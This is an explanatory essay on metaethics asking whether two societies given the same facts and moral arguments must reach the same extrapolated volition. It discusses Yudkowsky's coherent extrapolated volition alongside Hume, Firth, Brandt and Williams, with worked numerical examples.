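# Whether Extrapolated Volition Can Differ Between Societies Given the Same Information and Moral Arguments

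## What an extrapolated volition is

An extrapolated volition (EV) is what a person would want after learning the relevant facts, hearing the relevant arguments and taking the time to think them over. The artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was looking for a goal to give a machine far more capable than its makers, and proposed that it work out what people would want if they were better placed to judge. He thought this was better than having the machine do whatever people ask, because people often ask for things by mistake. He also preferred it to a written list of moral principles, because whoever wrote the list would get some of them wrong. Philosophers had used similar ideas for more than a century, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person, and Yudkowsky later developed the idea into a theory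 of what the word "right" means.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's first example concerns a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A. In a plain sense, though, he wants box B, and Yudkowsky reserves the word *volition* for this sense of wanting.

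Yudkowsky gives several reasons not to simply hand Fred the box he asked for. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and he will predictably wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known the answer to one simple question of fact, he would have chosen box B. In Fred's case all of these reasons support the same choice, so it hardly matters which one we use. In other cases they can support different choices. A man who never finds out what was in the other box may be content with a choice he would not have made had he known. The last reason, which concerns what Fred would choose if he knew, carries over most directly to harder cases.

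The extrapolation in this example is easy to miss because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the Fred who does not. Yudkowsky therefore gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer from an invented people who have never heard of artificial intelligence (AI), and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred already has some relevant wishes. He would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he does not know what either is. But to specify the code himself, he would need years of schooling, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. By then he would have rejected many of the beliefs he grew up with, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise the person he had become.

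Yudkowsky calls this gap *distance*, meaning how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. For a slave-owner in archaic Greece who came to condemn slavery, the distance would presumably be at least medium.

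### The clauses of the 2004 definition

Yudkowsky defines the volition of humankind, in terms he admits are poetic, as our wish under several conditions, four of which describe changes to a mind.

The first is that we "knew more", as in the example of the boxes, where correcting Fred's belief about the diamond changes his choice. Even this simple clause has awkward cases. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant when he finds box A empty. Yudkowsky then calls Fred's volition on the matter *muddled*, meaning that it contradicts itself.

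"Thought faster" covers mistakes of reasoning. Suppose someone wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, and without learning any new facts about the world, they would see and prefer a neat way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, even with a mind that has more neurons, and he accepts that the original person may find the result harder to understand.

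The third clause, that we "were more the people we wished we were", differs from the first two because it changes what the person is like. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a being who hates nobody. That hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he gave up the mythology in which he first expressed it. With his hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

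Yudkowsky reduces Fred's hatred because Fred wishes to be free of it, not because hatred is bad by some outside standard. If a man were proud of his hatreds and hoped to become a better hater, the clause would apply to a different wish. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people lack the wish to be better, and says the wish looks culturally universal, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless because it rests on intuition alone.

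The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, and Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person you would become by making all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The extrapolation has to include conversation and the social pressures that make people kinder, though it may leave out influences that people would not want to count, such as trashy television. Yudkowsky wrote this clause with all of living humanity in mind, so anyone who uses it to compare two societies has to decide whether each grows up by itself or the two grow up together. Growing up together might well bring them closer, but then we would no longer be asking what each would have wanted on its own.

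Under the rest of the definition, the wish counts where people's extrapolations converge and their wishes cohere. People's own views about which of their desires should count help decide which ones do. Yudkowsky also lets the procedure rewrite itself if people would want that.

He told a reader that he meant to model each individual mind in detail, rather than find trends in the opinions of past and present humans and extend them. He would then predict what would happen if one inserted new knowledge into that mind, had the person sit and think for a year, or let the person grow up for fifty more years. So the extrapolated volition of the archaic Greeks is not whatever their descendants came to believe. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on the proposal, gives a reason for the distinction. Opinions can change through accident as well as through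 learning. In a thousand years, people might have damaged their own brains in a botched attempt to improve them, and the history of their opinions would include the resulting change.

### One person's volition, everyone's volition, and the word "right"

The proposal for a whole group, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), is to start with the EVs of its members and act on the parts that fit together. If no parts fit together, Yudkowsky allows that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense. A person can therefore have a definite EV on a subject even if their group has no CEV on it.

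CEV is a suggestion about what to build. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people would choose. That arrangement might turn out to be quite unlike CEV. He also denied that CEV had any moral authority, writing that if a machine running on it did something he disagreed with, he would be under no obligation to change his opinion.

EV can also serve as an account of what moral words mean. Yudkowsky suggests this in the 2004 paper, where he says he can only take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, and "call it the right answer". He developed the idea four years later in *The Meaning of Right*, which identifies rightness with a very large computation that nobody can write down. The computation covers whether people survive, whether they are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, including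 the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. His present values approximate its output. According to the theory's page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, the answer is fixed for each person at a single moment. That wording leaves open whether everyone has the same answer.

One could accept either idea without the other. Someone who thinks moral truth doesn't depend on what anybody wants might still favour CEV as a fair way for people who disagree to share a powerful machine, while someone who thinks EV is what "right" means might judge CEV far too dangerous to build. If two societies had different EVs, a builder of CEV would have an engineering problem. This would be a deeper problem for the theory of meaning, because the two societies might then mean different things by "right".

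### Information, ends and means

*Full information* here means knowledge of every non-moral fact that could affect what a person wants. We exclude moral facts to avoid circularity. If the facts we gave the Greeks included "slavery is wrong", we would have settled the result before the extrapolation began.

It is hard to say how much information an extrapolated volition requires. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds the requirement up in stages. A person must know about the thing they want and also about the alternatives, because they might prefer one they have never heard of. They must also be able to understand what they learn. To choose well between two films, they would have to know how each would affect them, which they may be able to learn only by watching both. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning requires a person to have experienced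 every life open to them, and some philosophers doubt that any single mind could.

What information can change depends on a distinction between two kinds of wanting. A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake. An *instrumental value* is something a person wants because of what it leads to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) Yudkowsky takes the case of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, and he wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. To pull them apart, Yudkowsky uses the standard formula for expected utility:

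EU(action) = the sum, over all outcomes, of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

Here U is how much the man values an outcome, and P is how likely he thinks that outcome is if he takes the action. Let U be 1 if his sister lives and 0 if she dies. He believes that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the drug. Suppose he instead believes that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, so that the two probabilities are swapped. He will then try just as hard to keep the drug away from her, even though U has not changed.

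Some moral disputes are about facts. Two people who argue over whether a gun ban would raise or lower crime may agree that crime is bad and disagree about the ban's effect. Yudkowsky does not think all moral disputes are factual. He says the argument over female circumcision is not really a factual one about how best to treat women fairly or make them happy.

If people's U and P were neatly separated, we could extrapolate their volition by correcting P and running the calculation again. Yudkowsky describes roughly this as the basic pattern of CEV in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by crazy88 and a co-author. For example, a person might reach for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. If the machine's knowledge replaces the person's, the model of that person chooses water. But Yudkowsky adds that real human decisions are too messy for this to be enough. In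 *The Meaning of Right* he goes further and says that he does not really have terminal values in the strict sense, because he does not consistently maximise anything.

This report therefore uses a looser term, *starting motives*, for the desires, cares and dispositions to be moved that a person has before extrapolation begins. They include Fred's hatred of Steve and his wish to be rid of hatred. They also include a tendency to be troubled by another person's pain, or to find an even split of a pie fair, even in someone who has never put such a thing into words. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation must start from these motives and "climb the mountain of your volition from the foothills of your current self".

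### Related ideas in philosophy

Three older ideas are easily confused with EV. In an *ideal observer theory*, an act is right if an imagined judge who is fully informed, impartial and calm would approve of it. The judge isn't modeled on any particular person, so everyone consults the same one.

In an *ideal adviser theory*, each person has their own adviser. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, which Shemmer examines, what is good for you is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want your actual self to want.

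The political philosopher John Rawls made famous *reflective equilibrium*, a method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a wide form of the method, in which one ideally also weighs every relevant argument for and against the principles.

EV is most like the ideal adviser theory, since it too starts from a particular person. Crazy88 and the co-author draw one distinction between the two. An ideal adviser theory is usually meant to define what is good for someone, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case, whereas CEV applied to one person is a way of finding out what is good for them, and can be useful even if it is somewhat inaccurate. That is a fair defense of CEV as a plan for a machine, but EV as a theory of "right" is a definition, so it also has to give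 a plausible answer in every case.

### The question about two societies

An extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more and had considered more arguments. Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) illustrate the idea by asking what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligent machine. An imagined critic in the Arbital article says that the Greeks, following their first thoughts, would have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Defenders answer that the Greeks should have told it to work out their extrapolated volition. This reassures us only if that volition would have been something we could live with. The Arbital article concedes that human beings probably do not all carry the same implicit moral questions, and that two people might expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. This casts doubt on the quick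 argument that the Greeks would have wanted something we could live with because the same facts and arguments must lead to the same answer.

Suppose everyone in a Greek town of the seventh century BC learned every non-moral fact we could learn, heard every correct moral argument we could hear, and had as long as they liked to think. Suppose we did the same. Would they and we then want the same things, or could we still want different things without either side being mistaken?

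## The argument that the same inputs must give the same answer

A reader of LessWrong raised nearly this question in *Rationality Quotes November 2012* (2012), a thread for sharing quotations. The conversation had wandered on to moral progress, and one commenter had suggested that we behave more in line with our CEV than Homer did with his. This confused the reader, who took a CEV to be whatever a person would want given all the correct moral arguments and all the information. What the reader wanted now could obviously change, but they had "a hard time seeing why my CEV could ever change". (Strictly this is an EV, as another commenter pointed out.)

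To explain the difficulty, the reader invented a parallel called the "Coherent Extrapolated Physical Theory", the theory of physics we would hold if we had all the information and all the correct arguments about physics. Physicists keep revising their theories, but the theory they would end with looks fixed. If moral reflection also has a fixed end, then Homer and a modern person should reach the same moral conclusions. The only exception the reader could think of was if the two societies consisted of fundamentally different kinds of beings.

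Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A society's extrapolated volition is what its members would want given all the information and all the correct moral arguments.
2. All the information is the same for every society.
3. All the correct moral arguments are the same for every society.
4. Once people have all the information and all the correct moral arguments, nothing else affects what they want.
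5. Therefore every society has the same extrapolated volition.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 leaves out part of Yudkowsky's 2004 definition, in which we also become more "the people we wished we were". That wish is a starting motive and can differ from person to person, so under his definition the result depends on more than facts and arguments. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "correct" means, since an argument might be correct for one hearer and not for another.

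The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which the questioner never stated. It is easy to assume without noticing, because the definition mentions information and arguments but not the person who receives them.

### Extrapolation as a function

We can put the person back by writing extrapolation as a function with four inputs:

E(m, F, A, r)

Here m is the starting motives, F is the facts, A is the correct moral arguments, and r is the extrapolation procedure and its route through the facts and arguments. For simplicity, let each society have a single set of starting motives, as if it were one person.

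The argument fixes F and A and concludes that the output is fixed too. But if two people each add 3 to a number, they are sure to get the same total only if they began with the same number. Likewise, for two societies X and Y,

E(m_X, F, A, r_X) = E(m_Y, F, A, r_Y)

holds for every choice of motives and routes only if E does not vary with m or r once F and A are in place. X and Y might still agree without this, by luck or because their motives and routes were alike to begin with. In that case the shared facts and arguments would not be enough to explain the agreement.

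A defender of the argument could accept that E gives different outputs for some conceivable minds, as long as it gives the same output for all the motives humans have ever started with and all the routes a reasonable procedure allows.

The first reply to the questioner in *Rationality Quotes November 2012* used the example of a rock, which is far outside the range of human minds. A rock would want nothing, however much information and however many correct moral arguments we gave it. So E varies with m at least somewhere. A mind that could hear the arguments would not have to accept their conclusions either, which answers the objection that a rock is an unfair test because it cannot hear them. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, another LessWrong essay, illustrates this with a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise asks Achilles to imagine somebody who accepts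 the premises of a proof but does not draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that if the others are true, so is the conclusion. The imagined person can accept that too and still not draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever.

The person in the dialogue is not disposed to draw conclusions from premises, and adding another premise cannot change that. Yudkowsky makes the same point about action. A mind that believes it is right to pull a toddler off the train tracks will do nothing unless something in it already turns such beliefs into movement. So however much we add to F and A, we still need an m for them to act on.

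None of this shows how far Homer's EV is from ours. Homer had plenty of motives, many of them presumably like our own. The commenter who brought up the rock thought a modern person's EV would be much closer to Homer's than to the rock's, though not obviously identical to Homer's. Another guessed that the difference was "very small but not exactly zero", and a third apparently expected it to be large. When someone asked how anybody had managed to check a CEV using only a human brain, a commenter replied that one can make a rough guess without doing the calculation. The commenter added that a person who could not even guess whether an action was more likely to be good or bad would have no way of deciding what to do.

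That is a reasonable defence of guessing, but the guess that the difference is small assumes that similar motives lead to similar volitions. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky compares a person's morality to a compact specification that unfolds into something much larger. His example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with only six states and two symbols, which writes more than 10^1439 ones before it halts. He uses it to explain how someone could be wrong about what his own morality implies. But the example also shows that a small difference can have a large effect, since changing one entry in the machine's table of rules might make it halt after a few steps or never halt at all. Human volitions may be far less sensitive to small differences in motives, but somebody would have to show this.

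### The comparison with physics

The questioner soon noticed a gap in their own comparison with physics. The final theory of physics depends on basic physical facts that could have been different, and a CEV may likewise depend on basic wants that could have been different. The questioner asked whether this meant agreeing to disagree with an ancient Greek about morality. The commenter who had brought up the rock was inclined to say that the two would mean different things by "good", but felt that this avoided the question and settled for "I don't know".

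If basic wants are contingent and play the role in morality that basic physical facts play in physics, then Homer and a modern reader may be like two physicists in universes with different forces. Each physicist could reason faultlessly about their own universe and reach a different theory. If each also learned about the other's universe, they would agree about both. Similarly, with full information, Homer and the modern reader would know exactly what each other wants, but neither would necessarily come to want what the other wants.

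Real physicists share one universe, and it corrects them both. Suppose one physicist gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a theory and another gives 100 to 1 against it. They then see the results of twenty independent experiments, each of which is twice as probable if the theory is true as it is if the theory is false. By Bayes' rule, each physicist multiplies their odds by 2 for every result:

new odds = old odds × 2^20, or about 1,050,000 times the old odds

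The doubter now gives odds of about 10,500 to 1 in favour, and the believer about 105 million to 1. Both are practically certain of the same thing, and their starting opinions hardly matter.

Even here, evidence helps only a mind that reasons in the right way. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* describes possible minds that expect a thing to happen less often the more often it has happened. If we objected that this way of thinking had never worked, they would take that as a reason to expect it to work next time. The essay also borrows Yudkowsky's example of a mind drawing from an urn of ten balls. The mind is certain that each ball went in independently, with a 1/4 chance of being red. After drawing three red balls in a row, it still gives the fourth a 1/4 chance of being red, because on its assumptions the color of one ball carries no information about the others.

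The final theory of physics therefore also depends on who is doing the reasoning. The essay concludes that if this does not threaten objective truth in physics, then the lack of an argument that would persuade every possible mind does not threaten objective truth in morality. This is a good answer to someone who gave up on moral truth because rocks cannot be persuaded, but it gives much less support to the claim that two societies must come to want the same things.

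The first comment on the essay explains why by separating two things people may mean by a universally compelling argument. One is an argument that would persuade any mind, and no subject has such arguments. The other is an argument that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter expects every mind of that sort to accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as approximations. But a sane and intelligent machine that wanted only paperclips could hear every argument for valuing life and justice and still not value them. Another participant suspected that "sane" was just a name for whoever agrees with us. Someone replied that a sane mind tends to draw true inferences from many kinds of evidence, a standard that two people who want different things could both meet.

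The shared universe pushes people's beliefs toward agreement, so the argument requires something that does the same for their wants. Consistency helps, since it rules out wanting things that cannot go together, but a great many different sets of wants are consistent. An objective moral fact might help more, if people could discover it and would then want what it required. The second condition does not follow automatically from the first. One participant in the same discussion held that the paperclip machine knows what is moral and doesn't care.

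Shared human nature seems to me the best candidate, but it enters the function as part of m. If we and Homer would end up agreeing because people everywhere start with much the same motives, the argument's conclusion may be true, but not because of premise 4.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that there are objective moral values. According to Farr's *How Queer?*, he attributed scientific disagreement to inadequate evidence but found it hardly plausible to explain moral disagreement the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* reports that he thought moral judgments reflect participation in different ways of life. His example was two cultures that disagree about monogamy.

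If Mackie is right, we should be less confident that more evidence would end a dispute between cultures over monogamy. But no culture has had full information, and people's way of life affects which facts they come across. Two cultures might disagree about monogamy partly because each has seen only its own kind of marriage. We therefore can't infer from their disagreement today whether they would still disagree after extrapolation.

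### Two societies and a duel

In an invented example, societies X and Y agree on the facts but weigh their motives differently. Both care only about honour and safety. X gives honour a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and Y does the reverse. "Honour" here means the esteem of one's neighbours, so how much of it an act brings is a question of fact. Both societies score duelling at 10 for honour and 2 for safety, and abstaining at 3 for honour and 9 for safety.

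We get X's total for duelling by multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. We calculate the other totals the same way.

| Option | Honour | Safety | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duelling, as both societies first believe | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Abstaining | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Duelling, given full information | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

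X prefers duelling by 7.6 to 4.8, and Y prefers abstaining by 7.2 to 4.4. They agree about what duelling leads to, so neither can persuade the other by correcting a belief.

Now suppose that both beliefs about honour were wrong. With full information, the societies learn that the neighbours attribute a victory to a steady hand and think little better of the winner. Duelling's honour score falls to 4. Both societies now abstain, X by 4.8 to 3.4 and Y by 7.2 to 2.6. X still gives honour more than twice the weight that Y does, so a visitor who saw only that both abstain could wrongly conclude that they had come to share a morality.

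The two societies agree on a *verdict*, which is a judgment about what to do in a particular case, but their *values*, which here are the weights, still differ, so they may disagree about the next case. Suppose somebody proposes fighting with blunted swords, which scores 8 for honour and 5 for safety. X's total is 7.1, well above its 4.8 for abstaining, so X takes up the sport. Y's total is 5.9, below its 7.2 for abstaining, so Y abstains.

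A society's verdict can also depend on exactly how much weight it gives honour. Under the original beliefs, a society prefers duelling if that weight is above 0.5, so societies with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would disagree despite having almost the same values. With full information, the threshold rises to 0.875. X and Y agree because both are below it, but a society with a weight of 0.9 would still prefer duelling.

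Conversely, people can share values and disagree on verdicts. One commenter in *Rationality Quotes November 2012* imagined a medieval lord who wants the best for his peasants, much as the commenter would, but thinks only harsh discipline will save them from idleness. If we corrected the lord's belief, he would presumably relent. This is a charitable picture, since a lord who cared mainly about his rents might have said the same things about idleness. We could tell the two apart only by changing the belief and seeing what each did.

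So far the new information has changed only the scores, but it might also change the weights. The people of X might come to care less about honour after meeting the families of men who died in duels. Whether X and Y would then agree depends on how reflection changes the weights, which it might do in more than one way.

Suppose each year of reflection closes half the gap between a society's weight on honour and 0.4. X's weight goes from 0.7 to 0.55 to 0.475, Y's goes from 0.3 to 0.35 to 0.375, and both approach 0.4. The starting weights make no difference to the result, as premise 4 requires. Suppose instead that reflection moves any weight above 0.5 towards 0.8 and any weight below 0.5 towards 0.2. X and Y then end up further apart than they began, even though they have considered the same facts and arguments.

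Mathematicians call such an end point an *attractor*, and the set of starting points that lead to it the attractor's *basin*. A commenter in the 2012 thread suggested that human societies might have a huge number of attractors, and so no single CEV. On this view, the world might be moving towards liberal democracy only because it is already in that basin. As another participant pointed out, this describes where a society's attitudes drift over time, which is not what CEV means. But reflection could also have several attractors.

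In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great on its own terms*, one participant defends the opposite hope, that it shouldn't matter who carries out the extrapolation because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well". Another participant had called this "literally false". The defender also points out that the universe is very large and that people's self-interested preferences are mostly about their own lives, so people with different values could often live differently. In our example, X could have its blunted swords while Y stayed at home. That might keep the peace, but it wouldn't give the two societies the same EV, and it wouldn't satisfy Y if Y wanted nobody anywhere to fight.

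### Ways out of the argument

Someone who thinks our extrapolated volition could differ from that of the archaic Greeks can resist the argument in several ways. One can also accept its conclusion.

- The two societies might consist of different beings, as the questioner suggested, in the sense that they start with different motives. The duelling example needs only different weights on the same two wants. Some philosophers hold that all of a person's reasons depend on such motives.
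- The inputs might differ after all, if an argument can be correct for one hearer and not for another, or if the facts that bear on each society's wants are not the same.
- The routes might differ. Two societies could start with the same motives, meet the same facts and arguments in a different order, and come to want different things.
- The societies might combine their members' volitions by different rules, or contain different mixtures of people. If seven people in ten put honour first in one town and three in ten do in another, a majority vote will go differently in each, even if both towns contain the same two sorts of people.
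- One could accept that there is a single answer. That means holding either that human beings start out alike enough, and reflect in ways alike enough, to end up in the same place, or that reflection would bring them together from wherever they started.

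## Starting motives as a further input

A rock wants nothing no matter how much we tell it, so extrapolation needs at least some starting motives. It would be more surprising if the result still depended on starting motives among minds that can follow any argument and never make a mistake. The best-known reason to think it does comes from the philosopher David Hume. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, quotes his dictum that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

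### What reason can do to a desire

Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people can use reason to work out how ideas relate to one another, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what, but that neither use gives them a goal. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and someone who didn't care about debts could do the same sum and feel no pull to act on it. Hume also held that a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent the world, so it cannot be true or false. In his view, a desire can be called unreasonable only when it depends on a false belief, either that something exists or that an action will achieve a certain end. A man who had made neither mistake could therefore prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason.

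If Hume is right, facts and arguments correct our beliefs, and any desire that doesn't rest on a false belief can survive extrapolation unchanged. *The Primacy of the Passions*, a modern defence of a similar view, treats desires as the input to evaluative thinking and those desires, put in order by reflection, as its output.

Gibbard, an American philosopher, illustrates the role of such desires in everyday thinking with a man deciding whether to go to the store. One reason to go is that he can buy cigarettes, which he wants because he would enjoy smoking them. If he asks himself why enjoyment should count, he may have no further reason to give. He just counts enjoyment in favour of things and suffering against them. Gibbard calls this an intuition and thinks all planning rests on some intuitions. News about lung disease might well stop the man smoking, but only because he already counts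 suffering against things.

Hume's claim is meant to hold even for a perfect reasoner, unlike claims about how people usually think. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose work Gibbard discusses, argues that people mostly jump to moral conclusions and construct the justifications afterwards. But Haidt allows that reasoning can work when people have enough time, want to be accurate and have no earlier judgment to defend. Extrapolation would provide at least the time, so we can infer little from our poor record about what we would conclude after it.

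*Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) begins from a puzzle: moral judgments seem to express beliefs and to bring some motive to act, yet motives seem to require desires. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, reject the last claim and hold that a belief about what is right can move a person without a desire. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, notes that Nagel could accuse his opponents of making their claim trivial by using "desire" for anything that motivates. That complaint about the word is fair, but it matters less to extrapolation, because starting motives include dispositions to be moved by beliefs. If the belief that an act is cruel stops one person and doesn't move another, they have different starting motives, whether or not we call the difference a desire.

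### Observers with nothing at stake

The philosopher Roderick Firth tried to describe a judge whose personal motives would not affect the verdict. His 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" is perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory, according to the philosopher Kawall. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly, an ability Firth called omnipercipience. The observer is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. For Firth, calling an act right means that any such observer would react to it in a certain way.

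Firth removes a person's own stake in the matter and their passions about it from m, the starting motives in the function E. If what remains is the same in everyone, the observers will agree.

Richard Brandt, who had studied the moral views of the Hopi, objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act. Brandt nonetheless adopted a version of Firth's approach in his own early work.

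A case borrowed from Gibbard shows how. Two canoes have capsized, and a father on the bank can save either his daughter, who was in the far canoe, or two children of strangers, who are nearer. Suppose two of Firth's observers judge him. Neither knows the father or has a child in the water, and both can imagine drowning, or losing a daughter, as vividly as anyone could. But one grew up among people who put family first, and the other among people who think the number of lives saved matters most. The first might approve if the father saves his daughter, and the second might not. Being disinterested stops the observers from favouring their own children, but it doesn't settle how far a father may favour his.

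Firth replied to Brandt the same year. His theory can allow for a split among the observers because its definition refers to "any" ideal observer, meaning every one. If they split over the father, it is false that every ideal observer would approve and also false that every one would disapprove. The father's choice is then neither right nor wrong in Firth's sense, and this answer is the same for everybody. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement (2022)* defends Firth's theory as one on which people who argue about morality genuinely disagree. Where the observers split, though, both sides would be mistaken, whereas people who expect full information to settle an argument hope it will show which side is right.

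A defender could also add qualities to the observer until the split disappears. Equal concern for every child would be enough here. But then the added quality produces the agreement, and anyone from the family-first society will want to know why an ideal observer must have it.

Even if all of Firth's observers agreed, two actual people might still have different extrapolated volitions. Firth removes a person's stake and passions whether or not the person wants this, whereas Yudkowsky reduces Fred's hatred only because Fred wants to be rid of it.

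### Desires that survive the facts

By 1979, when he published *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt was working with the desires of actual people. He proposed to test a desire by having the person repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. He called this *cognitive psychotherapy*. As Sennett explains, Brandt excluded anything that might introduce somebody's values: the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. He thought we could then replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

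The test is meant for things people want for their own sake. Learning that a glass contains bleach can remove someone's wish to drink from it, but it is less obvious how facts could remove a terminal value. To explain this, Brandt relied on the psychology of learning. People pick up many of their desires by association, and repeated exposure to the real thing can gradually remove the association.

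Suppose Anna wants to be a judge for its own sake because her parents always spoke of judges with pride. In daily sessions, she now pictures the actual job, with its long files and nobody showing pride. If each session removes a tenth of the remaining desire, about 4 per cent is left after thirty sessions (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). Her brother Ben wants to be a judge just as much, but he learned to want it so early and so thoroughly that the sessions have no effect on him. By Brandt's test, Anna's desire is irrational and Ben's is rational.

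Brandt knew that his definition had this result, and wrote that some desires resist the process because people learned them so firmly when they were young. Sennett thinks he accepted this too calmly. An alcoholic might know exactly what drinking has done to his family, job and friendships and still want to drink, and Brandt would have to call that desire rational. Sennett suggests a further category, *non-rational*, for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. That seems to describe Ben's desire better, but it doesn't make what he wants any more similar to what Anna wants.

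The same thing could happen to whole societies. If one society teaches honour to every young child, and in another people learn it as adults, the first might keep its love of honour through the test and the second lose it, even if both cared about honour equally beforehand. So m has to include how firmly a desire is rooted as well as how strong it is. But Brandt counted among the irrational desires some that a culture instils artificially and that experience of the thing itself would never have produced. His test would presumably remove some of the differences between societies, but nobody has put a society through it, so we can only guess how much difference would remain.

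Brandt's own moral theory may depend on starting motives more than he realised. He argued that people who had been through the process would choose to live under roughly the moral code that does most for everyone's welfare. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that this choice depends mainly on the benevolence people already had, and less on their exposure to facts. If so, someone who started without benevolence might end up wanting a different code.

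### Reasoning from the motives one has

Brandt's test leaves out much of how people change one another's minds. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, gives reasoning a larger role. In the sense he defends, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some element of their *subjective motivational set*, or S. S contains desires, but also loyalties, projects, habits of evaluation and patterns of emotional reaction, so it is close to what m stands for here.

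Not everything in S provides a reason. A man who mistakes petrol for gin may want to drink what is in the bottle, but Williams says he has no reason to, because that desire depends on a false belief. Deliberation can also do much more than correct such mistakes. People can find a more pleasant way to get what they want, fit two aims together by pursuing them at different times, or decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can work out what would make it entertaining. People can also lose a desire or gain a new one by imagining concretely what it would be like to get what they want.

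The last book of Homer's *Iliad* has a good example. Achilles has killed the Trojan prince Hector and abused the body, and Hector's father, Priam, comes to beg for it. Zeus has already ordered Achilles to give the body up. Priam asks him to think of his own father, and Achilles weeps and pities the old man. Priam has told him almost nothing new, but has made vivid something he already cared about. This appeal to Achilles' imagination changes only some of his motives. He promises a truce for the funeral, after which the war will go on.

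Williams takes an example from a Henry James story in which a person has no relevant motive to appeal to. Owen Wingrave comes from a family of soldiers, who insist that family honour gives him a reason to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S (his subjective motivational set) would lead him to join. His family would not withdraw the claim if they knew this, because they mean that the reason is there whatever Owen wants. Williams calls this kind of reason *external*.

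Williams doubts that there are any external reasons, meaning reasons a person has regardless of his existing motives. He argues that a reason has to be something a person could act on, and that only what motivates people can explain what they do. Suppose Owen's family says he has a reason to join the army for the sake of family honour, though he has no motive to. To join for that reason, he would have to come to believe that it was a reason and thereby gain the motive. For his family to be right, he would have to gain it by deliberating correctly, but he can deliberate only from motives he already has. If those motives led him to the new one, the reason was internal all along, and if they didn't, he had nothing to deliberate from. One could reply that Owen can start from a general wish, shared by all rational people, to do whatever there is reason to do. Williams answers that this only postpones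 the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen would be believing if he believed there was such a reason.

Williams adds that a man who does believe in reasons of family honour has certain dispositions to act, approve and feel. Owen's relatives presumably have them. If Williams is right, Owen and his relatives could all deliberate soundly, with the same information, and still want different things. Michael Smith and Derek Parfit expected people who reason as well as possible to converge, but that depends on whether a correct argument can give someone a motive they could not have reached from the motives they already had.

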